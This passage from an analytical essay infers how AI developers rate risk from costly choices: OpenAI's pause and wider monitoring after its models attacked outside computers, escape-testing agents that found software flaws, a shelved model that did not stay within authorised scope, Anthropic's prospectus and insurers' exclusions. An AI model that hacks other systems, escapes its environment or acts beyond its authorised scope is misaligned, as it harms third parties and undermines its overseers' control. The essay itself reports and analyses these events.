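These losses are largely OpenAI's own, which makes the decision more informative than most. When a company's models attack someone else's computers from its research clusters, the company faces lawsuits and investigations. It can avoid them by stopping, whatever its rivals do. But for the same reason, the decision is evidence only about how the company views this kind of harm. A developer could pause to stop its models from hacking other companies whether it thought the chance of a global catastrophe was tiny or large.

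The length of a pause may reflect how long repairs took rather than how worried the developer was. If OpenAI needed 11 days to fix the weaknesses, it would have paused for 11 days whether the repairs were worth slightly more than the delay or a hundred times more. In September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The number of flaws probably affected the length of the pause at least as much as anyone's estimate of the risk.

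The order in which work resumed is also hard to interpret. When OpenAI restarted its largest run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. The smaller runs may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have had less to gain from them.

The change in OpenAI's monitoring may be a better clue. Before July, the company concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Afterwards it began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Suppose this covers work that needs $5 billion of computing power a year, so that monitoring costs $1 billion. If the potential loss is $40 billion, monitoring is worthwhile only if it lowers the annual probability of that loss by at least 2.5 percentage points. OpenAI seems to have thought full monitoring wasn't worth the cost before the incident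 but was afterwards. If nothing else changed, its estimate of the risk must have risen.

The potential loss probably rose too. A second attack would look much worse than the first, because OpenAI could no longer say it hadn't known. The company also had to consider governments. It had voluntarily told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, according to an official quoted by Axios. A developer that had learned nothing new about the danger might still have paused to reassure regulators, avoid legal trouble, or protect its own systems from its models. Protecting its own systems is a reason to stop even if the public is in no danger.

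### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Under the launch rule, shelving the model implies that OpenAI expected to lose more than it would gain from the release. But it already had Astra on the market, so it stood to gain only the extra money a slightly better model would have earned until the next one was ready. If that gain was $200 million and the potential loss was $40 billion, the decision implies a risk estimate of at least 0.5%.

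Suppose that the original Astra, which was a larger improvement on the model before it, had been worth $2 billion to OpenAI, and that the company would have released it at any risk up to 5%. OpenAI could then have estimated the risk at 3% for both models and still released the original Astra while shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider who concluded that OpenAI considered GPT-6.1 Astra more dangerous would be assuming that the two releases were equally valuable.

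OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. If that release was worth no more than releasing GPT-6.1 would have been, and the potential loss was no smaller, OpenAI must have thought the newer model was safer. We can conclude this without knowing the gain or the loss, but it only ranks the two models by how safe OpenAI thought they were. A rival's launch in the meantime could also have made releasing Astra more valuable, in which case the conclusion wouldn't follow.

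A developer could also shelve a model like this for ordinary commercial reasons. Customers don't want an AI agent that does things they haven't authorised, so OpenAI may have judged the model a poor product. If its successor was only weeks away, waiting would also have done the business little harm. After a summer of incidents, legal exposure may have mattered more than either of these.

### What Anthropic told investors

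Anthropic publicly filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. Investors in the United States can sue a company for false or misleading statements in such a document, so its contents deserve more weight than statements in an interview. Anthropic (2026) announced that the filing took legal effect on 18 November, and the shares began trading the next day.

KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But Mills also counts 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, so the length of a risk section evidently depends on more than how dangerous the product is.

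Legal liability also pushes companies only toward including warnings. Suppose that adding a warning lowers the value of the share sale by $1 million, and leaving it out would expose the company to $10 billion in claims if the harm occurred. The company should include the warning if it puts the risk above one in 10,000. We can therefore infer from most of the warnings only that Anthropic's lawyers couldn't dismiss the danger completely. We can't infer even that from a warning about human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

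Readers disagree about whether the filing exaggerates. Mills calls its warnings the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and wants to sound like a normal company. They probably disagree because Mills is comparing the filing with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with Anthropic's earlier statements about AI.

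The prospectus is more useful for working out what Anthropic stands to gain and lose. The Tech Portal reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week, and a company value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares that could exist. Suppose delaying a new model by four weeks would cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue during that time, or about $520 million. Many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so most of this would be lost profit. The delay would be worthwhile for the owners if it reduced the chance of a company-destroying disaster by about one in 2,900.

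This makes any launch look like a sign of great confidence, because the owners have so much to lose. But the calculation ignores competition. If a four-week delay also gave the company a 5% chance of falling behind and becoming worthless, the delay would cost another $75 billion. To be worthwhile, it would then have to lower the chance of disaster by about five percentage points, roughly 145 times the reduction needed without competition. We have no good way to tell which figure is closer to what Anthropic believes.

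We also have to decide whose losses to count. The company's seven founders hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either of them. The $1.5 trillion roughly measures what investors could lose, but the people who decide whether to launch may care about other things.

According to KSAT, Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any leading AI system could damage its business through backlash and new regulation, even if its own models caused no harm. Such a loss partly cancels out in the race condition, so Anthropic's decisions will reveal less about these incidents than about failures that hurt Anthropic alone.

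OpenAI hasn't published a comparable document. When it does, analysts can compare what two leading developers say under the same law. Differences in how they describe the same risk may be more informative than anything in either filing alone.

### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers also have to judge how risky AI is, and they lose money if they underestimate it. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from their business policies, and link this to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Anthropic doesn't expect to find full cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophic AI incident.

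An insurer's decision has a big advantage as evidence, because the policy states the most the insurer could lose. Suppose an insurer charges $2 million for a policy that pays $100 million if an AI system causes serious harm. If we ignore its running costs, the insurer must think the chance of paying out is at most 2%.

An exclusion is less informative because it has no price. The insurer may have thought the expected claims were higher than any premium customers would pay, or it may have refused because many customers could claim at once. Suppose it sells 1,000 of these policies, and each has a 1% chance of a claim. It would collect $2 billion in premiums and expect to pay $1 billion. If the claims are independent, it will almost certainly make money. If all the customers use the same AI model and one flaw would trigger every claim, there is a 1% chance that it will owe $100 billion. Many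 insurers would refuse that risk, even though each policy looks profitable.

Insurers also know less than developers about the systems they insure. A developer with worrying test results has more reason to buy cover, so an insurer should expect its customers to be riskier than average. It also faces the winner's curse, since the insurer that offers the lowest premium has probably underestimated the risk. A careful insurer might therefore exclude AI because it can't tell good developers from bad ones, even if it doesn't think the average system is very dangerous.

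The exclusions mostly concern ordinary business liabilities, such as a company's AI system giving harmful advice to its customers, so they are weak evidence about extinction risk. They also reflect the insurer's assessment, which may differ greatly from the developer's.

The lack of insurance makes developers' decisions slightly easier to interpret. A fully insured developer might launch a system it considers dangerous because its insurer would pay for the damage. An uninsured developer has to pay for the damage itself, at least until it runs out of money, so its decision to launch is better evidence that it thinks the risk is low.
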